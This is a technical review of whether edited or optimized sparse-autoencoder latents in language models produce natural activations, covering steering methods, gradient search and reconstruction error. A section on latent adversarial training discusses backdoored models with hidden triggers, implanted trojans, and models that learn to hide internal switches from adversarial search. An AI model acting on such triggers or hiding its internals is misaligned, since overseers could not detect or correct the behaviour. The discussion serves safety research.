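# Do optimized dictionary latents decode to activations the model could ever naturally produce?

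## How latents are edited, and three meanings of "naturally produce"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal vectors of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a language, a landmark, or a mistake in computer code. Researchers use the dictionary to see what a model represents as it processes text. They also use it to steer the model, which means making a direction stronger or weaker, letting the model continue from the altered vector, and observing what it does.

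An SAE can turn any setting of its latents into a vector, and the rest of the model will run on that vector whether or not any text could have produced it. A striking change in behaviour during a steering experiment may therefore reveal how the model ordinarily works, or it may be an artifact of giving the later layers an input unlike any they receive in normal use. To tell which, we need a precise account of what an edit does and what it means for a model to produce a vector "naturally".

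### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. An activation is the value of the vector at one token after one layer, and a natural activation is one that the unedited model computes on some input. Layers also use the vectors of earlier tokens, through the attention mechanism, so the later part of the model depends on more than one activation.

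An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x with d entries, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard definitions, which in column notation are:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The code z is a vector with one entry for each latent (dictionary item), measuring how strongly that latent is active. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In the simplest design, σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction d_i of latent i, so decoding is a weighted sum: x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … , where b_dec is a constant vector.

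Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss with two parts, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write as:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all latent values, which pushes the SAE to use few latents, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, an SAE can reduce the penalty by pairing tiny latent values with very long directions. TopK SAEs don't need this penalty because k fixes the number of active latents.

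The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has entries. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set of SAEs for the Qwen models, uses dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 latents for activations of 2,048 to 5,120 entries, with 50 or 100 latents active at a time. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262,000 latents, with roughly 30 to 60 active, for most uses of Google's Gemma 3 SAEs. Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.

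With more latents than dimensions, the decoder directions cannot all be independent. Different codes can therefore decode to exactly the same vector.

### Addition, clamping and replacement

The plainest edit adds a multiple of one decoder direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αd_i

A positive α strengthens the latent's direction and a negative one weakens it. *Qwen-Scope* reports that a Qwen model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they were active, found one for Chinese text near the top, and subtracted its direction during generation. The answer then stayed in English. Adding a direction doesn't use the encoder or change the reconstruction error. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses decoder directions as steering vectors to keep reconstruction error out of the edited activation.

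Clamping holds a latent at a fixed value c whatever the input. In the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, one splits x into the reconstruction x̂ and the error e, changes entry i of the code to c, decodes the changed code and adds e back. Everything except the one latent cancels, which leaves:

x′ = x + (c − z_i)d_i

Clamping is thus addition with a strength that varies from token to token. If c is 10, clamping adds 7 to a latent at 3 and subtracts 2 from a latent at 12. The value c may be negative, though encoders of this type never output negative values. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found clamping less effective on average than plain addition on Gemma models.

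Replacement swaps the activation for a decoded code z′. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this version, in which the SAE passes its reconstruction to the next component and adding back the error e is optional. With the error added back, the result is x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z), which is addition along several directions at once. Without it, the edit also subtracts e from every activation it touches, so the activation changes even when the researcher leaves the code unchanged. The experiment then mixes the effect of the chosen latents with the effect of deleting whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

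In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write edits that keep the reconstruction error as x′ = x + Δ(x). Δ is constant for steering by addition, −z_i d_i for switching a latent off, and (μ_i − z_i)d_i for holding the latent at its reference mean μ_i. For all of these edits, the question is whether x + Δ(x) is an activation the model could naturally produce.

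### Reachable, typical, natively processed

"Could the model naturally produce this activation?" can mean at least three things. An activation is *reachable* if some prompt makes the unedited model produce exactly this vector at this layer. It is *typical* if it lies where natural activations are common, by some stated measure such as the distance to the nearest one. It is *natively processed* if the later layers process it with the same computation they use on natural activations. An activation can meet one of these definitions without meeting another, but papers on steering often don't distinguish them when they call an activation "off-manifold", a metaphor in which natural activations form a curved surface.

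Some reachable activations are not typical. When the Qwen Team trained its SAEs, it filtered out activations of extreme length, which occurred especially at the first token of a text, to keep training stable. Ordinary prompts produce these activations, so they are reachable by definition, but their lengths are far from those of most activations. They might still be typical when compared only with other first-token activations, so a claim of typicality needs to specify both the measure and the population.

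If activations are treated as exact real numbers, typical ones are almost never reachable by a prompt. Prompts are finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so they could in principle be put in an infinite list, and so could the activations they produce. Any region of a continuous space contains more points than such a list can hold, so nearly every point near a natural activation is unreachable. Researchers have proved a similar result for steered activations. Unreachability alone is weak evidence against an experiment, because even a change too small to alter any output can make an activation unreachable.

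An activation can also be far from typical and still be harmless. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the null space of the next weight matrix W, which is the set of vectors v with Wv = 0. Adding such a v to an activation x, however long v is, doesn't change the result of multiplying by W, because W(x + v) = Wx. The paper extends this idea to the whole remainder of the network, where a change is null if the final output stays the same for every activation under consideration.

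The opposite failure is more worrying, and Grant and colleagues build a toy circuit to show it. Four input numbers feed three ReLU units, and a positive sum of the units means "class A". The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Either unit 1 or unit 2 fires on each class A input, and no unit fires on the class B inputs, so unit 3 is inactive on all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) raises the sum from 0 to 0.5 and flips the decision to A. The natural input (0, 1, 1, 0) gets the same score, so the output looks like a success, but unit 3 produced all of it. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, meaning a computation that natural inputs never use but an edited activation can trigger.

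Whether the edited vector counts as typical depends on the measure of typicality. It lies 0.87 from its nearest natural neighbour, and no two natural vectors are closer together than 1, so a nearest-neighbour test would pass it. A range test would fail it, because its last entry is −0.5 and natural values for that entry run from 0 to 1. Grant and colleagues warn that bringing edited activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

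If the activations at *all* token positions match those that a single prompt produces, the later layers compute exactly what they compute for that prompt. This guarantee doesn't hold for an edit at one position. A vector copied from another prompt is reachable, but attention now combines it with activations at other positions that may never have occurred alongside it.

Observing the model on natural text also doesn't settle how it will respond to an edit, as Guo and colleagues prove. Let F be the model's output as a function of its activations, pick a direction ζ at right angles to every difference between natural activations, and define a rival function F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁), where x₁ is any natural activation. The rival agrees with F on all natural data, but for any edit that leaves the span of the natural differences, one can choose ζ to give the edit's effect any size and either sign. In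 their experiments, the median steering edit had nearly all of its length outside the observed span. Much of that is due to small samples, since they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and the differences between eleven points span at most ten directions out of thousands. The proof rules out inferring the effect of turning up a latent from the kind of text it fires on, but with access to the model's weights, one can compute gradients to find how F itself responds to a small edit.

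### Two latents that never fire together

Suppose an SAE with zero bias reconstructs activations perfectly from two latents, whose decoder directions are orthogonal and have length 1. On real data each latent takes values from 0 to 10, but the two never fire together, so the natural activations form an L with one arm along each axis. A researcher who wants both latents as strong as possible searches for the code with the largest z₁ + z₂, keeping each latent within the range seen on real data.

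The search returns (10, 10), which has a score of 20 and a length of √200, or about 14.1. Natural activations reach at most 10 on either measure. The nearest natural points are (10, 0) and (0, 10), each 10 away.

The maximum, (10, 10), is the point of the permitted square farthest from the natural data, because a code's distance from the L is the smaller of its two values. A code picked at random from the square would be 3.3 away on average. A sparsity penalty on the chosen code does not help, because subtracting λ(z₁ + z₂) from the score reduces the reward for both latents equally and leaves the maximum at (10, 10) for any λ below 1.

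The code (10, 10) passes a *range check*, which tests whether each latent's value occurs on real data, but fails a *joint check*, which tests whether the values occur together. Grant and colleagues prove that a point can pass the first check and fail the second for every shape of natural activations they consider, except a box with sides parallel to the axes. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, for example, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

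Adding more latents makes the problem worse. If we set fifty latents to 10 each, and their directions are mutually perpendicular and no two ever fire together naturally, the score is 500, the decoded activation has length 70.7, and its distance to the nearest natural activation is 70. Counting active latents would not reveal the problem, since fifty is a normal number for an SAE that keeps the top 50.

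*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) set latents one by one in this way. It clamped a group of hazard-related latents, each to its own average over the cases where the model had correctly detected a hazard, or to twice that average. Even average values can combine into an unnatural code. If half the real cases in the two-latent example sit at (10, 0) and half at (0, 10), setting each latent to its average gives (5, 5), which is already 5 away from any natural code, and doubling the averages gives (10, 10).

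Edits to a single latent can also fail the range check. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a latent beyond its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas several related latents may rise together on real text. If so, the out-of-range value makes up for the related latents that weren't raised, and the edit is unusual both in that value and in raising the latent alone.

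A full joint check is infeasible for real dictionaries. About 32,000 latents form more than 500 million pairs, and even a code that passes on every pair can contain a triple that never occurs. Partial checks exist. *MetaSAEs* (2026) measures how often latents fire together and corrects for how often each fires on its own, so that latents don't look related just because they are frequent. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) compares the distribution of latent firing after an edit with the distribution on a reference dataset, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This comparison can detect a shift in the overall pattern, but a close match would not show that any single activation is natural.

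### A third latent, and encoding the result again

A *re-encoding check* decodes a chosen code, runs the encoder on the result, and tests whether the same code comes back. A code can pass this check even when its activation is far from natural data. In the two-latent example, suppose the encoder measures how far an activation extends along each decoder direction. The code (10, 10) then decodes to a vector that the encoder turns back into (10, 10), so the check passes, although the activation is as far from natural data as the permitted square allows.

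Suppose the dictionary also has a third latent, whose direction has length 1 and points along the diagonal between the other two. Setting it to 14.1 and the others to zero decodes to the same vector as before, so the codes (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 14.1) describe the same activation. The new code is sparser, since it uses one latent instead of two and its values add up to 14.1 instead of 20. A TopK encoder that keeps a single latent finds overlaps of 10, 10 and 14.1, keeps the last, and returns (0, 0, 14.1). It does not recover the chosen code, (10, 10, 0), even though the activation is unchanged and only the dictionary is different.

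SAE training is known to produce diagonal latents. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on tiny networks whose inputs always combined one feature from each of two sets, like a colour and a shape. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations instead of the underlying features, because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. The tendency largely persisted when three quarters of the inputs contained only a single feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) attributes the mixing to the number of active latents: an SAE allowed too few mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and one allowed too many finds degenerate solutions that also mix them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) document a related effect in language models, where a specific latent takes over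 the direction of a more general one, and the general latent does not fire on inputs where one would expect it to.

These findings also complicate the joint check. Suppose real text often contains both features at once, and the SAE encodes every such case with the diagonal latent alone. Latents 1 and 2 would then never fire together on real data, so a joint check would reject the code (10, 10, 0), even though it decodes to a natural activation. A test of typicality therefore has to cover the decoded vector as well as the latents.

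Another difficulty with re-encoding is that the encoder was trained on natural activations. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines the effect of feeding steering vectors directly to an SAE. These vectors are much shorter than activations, and the subtraction that creates them removes components that activations contain whatever the input. Rescaling does not restore these components. The problem is milder for an edited activation, which still contains most of the original, but the encoder's output becomes less trustworthy as the edit gets larger.

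A round trip through an actual input avoids part of this problem. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does this for a vision model by reconstructing an image from the edited internal features and running the image through the same encoder. Under dense steering, the paper's comparison method, the target feature's response was 180.9 inside the model and 28.7 after the round trip, a loss of about five sixths. Some of the loss may come from the image reconstruction, so the figure does not prove that no image could produce the full response. But the round trip comes closer to testing reachability than any comparison of codes, because it ends with a concrete input.

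### What the training loss leaves open

All of these mismatches come from the loss, which is averaged over natural activations and so includes only the codes the encoder assigns to them. Training keeps the decoded vectors for these codes close to real activations. It does not constrain any other code, but the decoder still turns each one into a vector, because it can compute a weighted sum for any weights.

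Almost all possible codes are unconstrained. With 32,768 latents, there are more than 10¹⁶¹ ways to choose which 50 are on, and any training run visits only a tiny fraction of them. This hardly matters when codes come from encoding real text, but it does when a researcher searches for a code that serves some goal, as *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does by gradient search. The SAE in that work has the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms in its loss, both computed on real activations, and neither by itself limits a later search. In the two-latent example, any search for a large z₁ + z₂ will leave the L unless the researcher adds a constraint that keeps it there.

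## Choosing latent values by gradient search

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* searches for a code that resembles those of a chosen class of responses. To make a model plan safe routes through a grid, for example, the method separately averages the codes for examples of safe, short and long routes. Gradient ascent then moves the code of a new response toward the safe average and away from the other two. The objective rewards the code for being closer to the safe average than to the others, but not for resembling codes that real text produces.

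### From class averages to an edited query

The method edits attention queries instead of the residual stream. For each token, an attention head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vector at every position so far, and converts the scores into weights. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions, so changing the query changes only the weights in that average.

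Each query head in one middle layer has its own SAE. On Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE turns a query of 128 entries into 512 latents. The average code of the labelled examples in class k is the prototype c_k. To steer a response, the model first writes an unsteered one, and the encoder turns the queries for the prompt and response into a starting code z. The search then maximizes the logarithm of

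P(t | z) = exp(−‖z − c_t‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖z − c_j‖²)

where t is the target class and the sum runs over all classes. P is close to 1 when the code is much nearer to the target prototype than to any other. Each step adds η times the gradient of log P to the code, with η set to 0.5 or 0.8, and the search stops when the squared length of the gradient falls to 0.001. The weights of the model and the SAEs stay fixed throughout. Finally, the decoder turns the code back into queries, which replace the originals at the same layer, and generation continues. The method doesn't add the reconstruction error back.

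### An objective with no finite optimum

The gradient of log P is

2(c_t − Σ_j P(j | z) c_j)

so the code z matters only through the probabilities. With two classes, the gradient becomes 2(1 − P(t | z))(c_t − c_o), where o is the other class. The code moves in a straight line, parallel to the difference between the two prototypes. P keeps rising along this line even after the code has passed the target prototype. No finite code maximizes the objective, and only the stopping rule ends the search.

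Suppose the two prototypes are 1 apart and the steps are small. The search stops about 1.6 beyond the target prototype, measured along the line through them. If they are 10 apart, it stops just past the midpoint, about 4.7 short of the target. Neither stopping point depends on where real codes are common.

The update can also make latents negative, which the encoder cannot do. If a latent is off for the current response and is more active on average in the other class, the gradient pushes it below zero. The search has no sparsity term either. A latent that fires on one example in twenty has a non-zero average, so prototypes have many more active latents than the individual codes they average. The gradient changes every latent on which the prototypes differ.

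The small number of classes restricts the search. Every gradient is a combination of differences between prototypes, so with three classes of route the code can move in at most two dimensions, however many latents it has. This leaves much less room for strange combinations of latent values than setting each latent freely would.

### Results on routes and written feedback

The route-planning task uses 15,250 text maps of grids, mostly up to 10 by 10, and models already fine-tuned on the task. A safe route has as few cells next to walls as possible. To count as a success, a route must follow the rules. A short or safe route must also match the best one, and a long route must be at least as long as the one a search algorithm finds.

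On Qwen, the method succeeded on 55.5% of short routes, 15.2% of safe ones and 8.4% of long ones. Putting examples in the prompt gave 29.3%, 3.7% and 3.2%. Adding a fixed vector to the SAE code, computed from the differences between class averages, gave 54.8%, 14.2% and 8.2%, so it achieved nearly all of the gain over prompting without a search. This may be because the gradient in the two-class formula always points along the same difference, so the search mostly determines how far to move each response. About a fifth of the steered routes on Qwen still broke a rule, as did more than half on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini.

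In the second task, Phi writes feedback on C++ programs at one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. GPT-4o judged 25.4% of the steered outputs to be at the intended level, and Claude judged 27.1% to be. Random guessing would give about 17%. Without steering, Phi's feedback is heavily skewed toward the "evaluate" level.

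One variant of the method keeps the code near a real one by subtracting γ‖z − z₀‖² from the objective, where z₀ is the response's original code. This penalty gives the search a finite optimum. The anchored version did about as well as the original method on Qwen's routes, with 56.0%, 14.5% and 7.4%. It failed on feedback, where GPT-4o placed at least 73% of the outputs at "evaluate" regardless of the target. According to the paper, this happened because the anchor stops the search from reaching distant prototypes.

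If that is right, steering the feedback required moving the code well away from its starting point. The final code could still be natural, since feedback at another level should have a different code. But the anchor penalizes movement equally whether it leads toward other real codes or away from all of them. A useful constraint would have to penalize the second kind of movement more than the first, and methods that learn what natural activations look like aim to do this.

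Using the target prototype as the code also worked less well. On Qwen, it produced successful short routes about 47% of the time, and the paper reports that the outputs were less varied. The prototype is an average of real codes and, like (5, 5) in the two-latent example, may not resemble any of them.

### Small changes and typical activations

The paper measures how much the edit changes later activations and the model's next-token probabilities relative to the unsteered run, but not whether the optimized queries are typical. Editing queries at layer 17 changed later activations 10 to 100 times less than editing the residual stream there.

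This is some reassurance, because an activation very close to a natural one is typical by a nearest-neighbour measure. But the unsteered run is only one natural run. If a prompt led the model to plan a safe route by itself, the activations would also change, perhaps a lot, and would score badly on this test despite being natural, whereas a small edit that triggered a hidden pathway would score well. A better test would be whether the optimized queries lie as close to the queries from the labelled safe-route examples as those lie to one another. The researchers already had these examples from building the prototypes.

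The lowest distortion figures come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On Qwen, optimizing the queries directly gave a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0024 between the steered and unsteered predictions, compared with 0.107 for adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Because the query method didn't use an SAE, its result is not evidence of how natural decoded codes are.

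However unnatural an edited query is, the attention head can only output a weighted average of the value vectors already present, so the edit cannot write an arbitrary vector into the residual stream. But the edit can still produce attention weights that no natural query would produce, or combine the outputs of several heads in a way that never occurs on real text.

The paper's attention maps partly show how the model uses the edited queries. In one example, steering toward a long route cut the attention on the goal cell from 0.312 to 0.115. The paper suggests that this makes the model more likely to move through other cells before heading for the goal. Finding out whether the model processes the edited queries as it does its own would require comparing these maps with those from runs in which it plans a long route unaided.

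### Auto Steer and its cost in coherence

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a plain-language request, such as "be funny". According to *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), it generates examples that do and do not show the requested behaviour, finds SAE latents that distinguish them, and optimizes the values of those latents. It outputs a short list of latents and their values, which a user can apply to the model on any prompt.

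Sprejer and colleagues tested the tool on 14 behaviours and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. They compared it with asking for the behaviour in the prompt, with combining the two methods, and with a control that used neither. GPT-4o-mini scored the written reasoning for behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
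|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but coherence on the smaller model fell by half. The damage was greatest for behaviours that exam answers rarely show. Steering the 8B model to be humorous reduced its accuracy to 32.2% and its coherence to 1.4, while steering it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%. Some of the accuracy loss came from responses that never gave an answer in the required format, which the researchers counted as wrong.

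Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the way steering changes activations, because prompting for the same behaviours did little harm. But prompting also had a weaker effect, so the comparison doesn't control for the strength of the behaviour. On the 8B model, combining prompting with Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone, with slightly better coherence and accuracy, so the strength of the behaviour doesn't fully explain the incoherence. The combination may work better because a prompt asking for humour already moves the activations toward those of humorous text, where the steering values fit better.

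That explanation is a guess, because the evaluation scored only outputs and did not examine activations. Activations far outside the usual range would naturally lead to incoherent text, but a typical activation in the wrong context could also disrupt an answer. Coherent text would not prove that the activations were typical, either.

### Tuning twenty latents for accuracy

In *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, Farhang, Erickson and Yue optimize latents to make a model better at a task. They give 24 example questions to Claude Sonnet 4 and ask it for ten concepts that should help answer them. They then search the written descriptions of 65,536 latents from a Goodfire SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and select the two closest to each concept, for a total of 20.

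The optimizer uses no gradients. It tries 100 settings of the 20 weights, choosing new ones in the light of earlier results (Bayesian optimization), and looks for the highest accuracy on 500 training questions. Each weight α_i is added to the value of its latent and must lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The method restores the reconstruction error, so the edit is plain addition along 20 directions:

x′ = x + α₁d₁ + … + α₂₀d₂₀

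The search therefore produces one fixed vector, which the method adds regardless of the input. If the decoder directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, this vector has a length of at most about 1.3. The limits on the weights keep the edit small, but all 20 latents can still change at once in a combination that never occurs on real text, and a latent that is off can become negative.

The tuned versions beat the unsteered model on XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning, and generalized much better than versions that tuned 20 random latents. Versions tuned only on English questions also did better in Portuguese, with some benefit in Japanese and Chinese. This makes it unlikely that the search merely exploited quirks of the English training questions. However, Farhang and colleagues did not measure whether the edited activations are typical. The transfer between languages doesn't show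 that they are, because the same vector could trigger the same unnatural computation in every language.

### Leaving the natural range on purpose

For some safety work, researchers want a search that goes beyond natural activations. Adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and then trains the model not to misbehave on them. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that the space of inputs may be too large for a practical search to find every catastrophic behaviour. Some inputs are also impossible to construct during training.

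Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. A deceptive model could behave well until those primes appear in its input. Adversarial training could not produce this trigger without factoring the number, but the trigger might well appear after the model's release.

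Christiano's solution is to let the adversary give a description of an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of an actual input. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. The overseers then judge how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description.

Latent adversarial training relaxes the task differently, by letting the adversary edit the model's activations. In Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), the adversary only has to find where the model represents whether the factors have appeared and flip that value, without factoring anything itself.

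The argument uses an over-approximation. Let N be the set of activations that inputs can produce at some layer, across all token positions, and let S be a larger set that contains N. If the model behaves acceptably for every activation in S, it behaves acceptably for every input, even if most of S is unreachable and far from typical.

Steering experiments usually rely on the opposite inference. Researchers find one activation in S that causes a behaviour and conclude that some input would make the model show that behaviour. This does not follow, because S may contain activations that no input produces. Such an activation can mislead researchers who are studying the model, but those training it to be safe may only waste some effort on it.

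### When the larger set is too small or too large

The guarantee requires that S contain the activations behind every real failure, and that some useful model can behave acceptably on all of S. Christiano's conditions for pseudo-inputs, as Hubinger quotes them, include the second requirement, that it must remain easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably. They also include a practical requirement that the adversary can easily find a failure if any exists. Otherwise, the search might find no failure because the adversary was weak.

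No amount of training can make a model behave as intended if an adversary can edit its activations without limit. Jermyn gives the example of a language model trained never to output the word "kill". An adversary that can edit the last layer can write the word there directly. Jermyn therefore proposes keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

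These limits can exclude the real failures from S. A commenter on the post returns to RSA-2048 and supposes that one internal value is very large when the model has seen the factors and very small otherwise. An adversary restricted to small changes cannot set that value directly. It would have to find small changes in earlier activations that together make the value large, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggests limiting the total amount of change instead, so that the adversary could make a few large changes or many small ones.

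Editing a latent freely can set it to the value that triggers the bad behaviour, but it can also set values that no input could produce. RSA-2048 does have factors, so some string would trigger the behaviour. Hubinger also considers triggers for which nobody knows whether a matching input exists. If no such input exists, the adversary has found a failure that can never happen. Training it away is harmless if the model can drop the behaviour without losing anything useful, but each impossible situation adds to what the model must handle.

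According to another comment, training might teach the model to hide its internal switches from the adversary instead of removing them. Jermyn agrees that training creates pressure to do this. A model that hid them would pass the search while remaining unsafe on S, and the guarantee would not apply.

### Latent adversarial training in practice

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the approach on three kinds of model. They note that real inputs cannot produce every internal state, and they see this as the source of the method's promise. Their training objective is

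min over θ of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i)

Here f is the part of the model before the chosen layer, g is the part after it, and θ is the weights of both. For each training example x_i with correct output y_i, the adversary searches for the change δ_i, of length at most ε, that makes the loss L as large as possible. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

Here, S is the set of activations within ε of those the training examples produce. Casper and colleagues also clip the edited activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep them out of irrelevant regions. Clipping still permits unnatural combinations of ordinary values, and it can exclude a real failure if the trigger produces a value more extreme than any in the batch.

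The researchers implanted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong response, in each model and then trained it further on data without the triggers. They compared latent attacks with attacks on the input (or on the word embeddings, for text) and with random changes to the activations. On an image classifier, latent attacks gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. They improved a combined measure of the two by 68% more than input attacks did for trojans triggered by a small image patch, but by only 1.5% more for trojans triggered by natural features. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%.

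On Llama 2 7B, latent attacks removed the same trojans better than embedding attacks did with one training dataset, but worse with another. Every method, including random changes, entrenched the trojans in some configurations. Casper and colleagues also found that latent attacks were sensitive to the choice of layer, and saw no principled way to choose ε.

The experiments support the claim that training against unreachable activations can improve behaviour on real inputs absent from training, but they do not establish the stronger guarantee. Nobody checked whether S contained the activations that the triggers produce, and the adversary's gradient ascent on the loss can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

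An adversary that searches over SAE codes may also never find a failure that depends on the part of an activation that the dictionary misses. Adding back the current input's reconstruction error does not solve this problem, because the input that triggers the failure would have a different error.

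## Swapping activations for their reconstructions, and what the dictionary leaves out

The mildest way to put a decoded vector into a model is to encode a natural activation and replace it with its reconstruction. The encoder sets the latent values, with no manual choice or search, so the only change to the activation is the loss of the reconstruction error e.

### Random points at the same distance

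In March 2024, Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, measured how much this swap disturbs GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with activations of 768 entries. The experiment used public SAEs for the residual stream and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation x, Gurnee compared the reconstruction x̂ with a random vector at the same distance from x, in a direction chosen without any preference. Each substitute replaced x at every token of one layer, and Gurnee measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original ones with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

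D(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

Here P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) is its probability after the swap. The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

Reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random vectors did, depending on the layer. The model's loss on the true next token also rose about 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of divergences shifted upward, so a few extreme tokens do not explain the average.

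One possible cause was shrinkage. The sparsity penalty pushes latent values down, so SAEs of this kind tend to produce reconstructions that are too short. Gurnee tested this by rescaling x to the length of x̂ without changing its direction, which left the predictions almost unchanged. Rescaling x̂ to the length of x damaged the predictions slightly more than using x̂ as it was. The damage therefore comes from the direction of the reconstruction.

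Another possibility was that SAE errors at different tokens resemble each other and add up, while random errors are independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token in each of 16,000 sequences. All the effects were smaller, but the reconstruction still changed the predictions at that token and the next more than twice as much as the random vector did, with one exception in layer 11.

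Individual tokens varied widely around these averages. Gurnee drew 500 random vectors for each of several tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, but many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, but rare tokens were no worse than common ones. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect there, because replacing the residual stream replaces the sum of all earlier layers' outputs.

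### Directions in which activations vary

Gurnee's post suggests that the random baseline may be too lenient. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, but 500 of them have little effect on the model's output. About half of a random error's squared length then lies in those 500 dimensions. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so an SAE error of the same length lying wholly in the other 500 dimensions would produce about twice the KL divergence without being unusual in any other way. By the same arithmetic, the ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would arise if only about 350 to 170 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions affected its output.

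A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post proposed an explanation more favorable to SAEs. Later layers read an activation along particular directions, and a random vector is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so the model may filter out its small effect on each as noise. An SAE that learned the right directions but got the latent values slightly wrong would concentrate its error on a few of those directions and have a larger effect. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then always do far more damage than random vectors, which the comparison with 500 random draws did not show.

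Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with better baselines. One, the "cov-random mixture", is the difference between two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, scaled to the length of the SAE error. This random change tends to be larger in directions where real activations vary more. Another, the "real mixture", uses the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data.

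Both baselines leave out the activation under test, x. Earlier work by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel moved x toward another activation y, along the direction y − x. This "real difference" includes −x, so each step partly erases what x contains, while an SAE error doesn't necessarily do so. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions changed the output more than mixtures did, so using them as the baseline would make SAE errors look better than they are.

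Most of the gap disappeared when the SAEs were compared with the mixtures. At layer 6, SAEs of various sparsities changed the predictions about as much as the cov-random mixture did. The match varied considerably at other layers, and the paper doesn't explain why. The two kinds of mixture had nearly the same effect, so the structure of real activations beyond their mean and covariance seems to matter little for this test.

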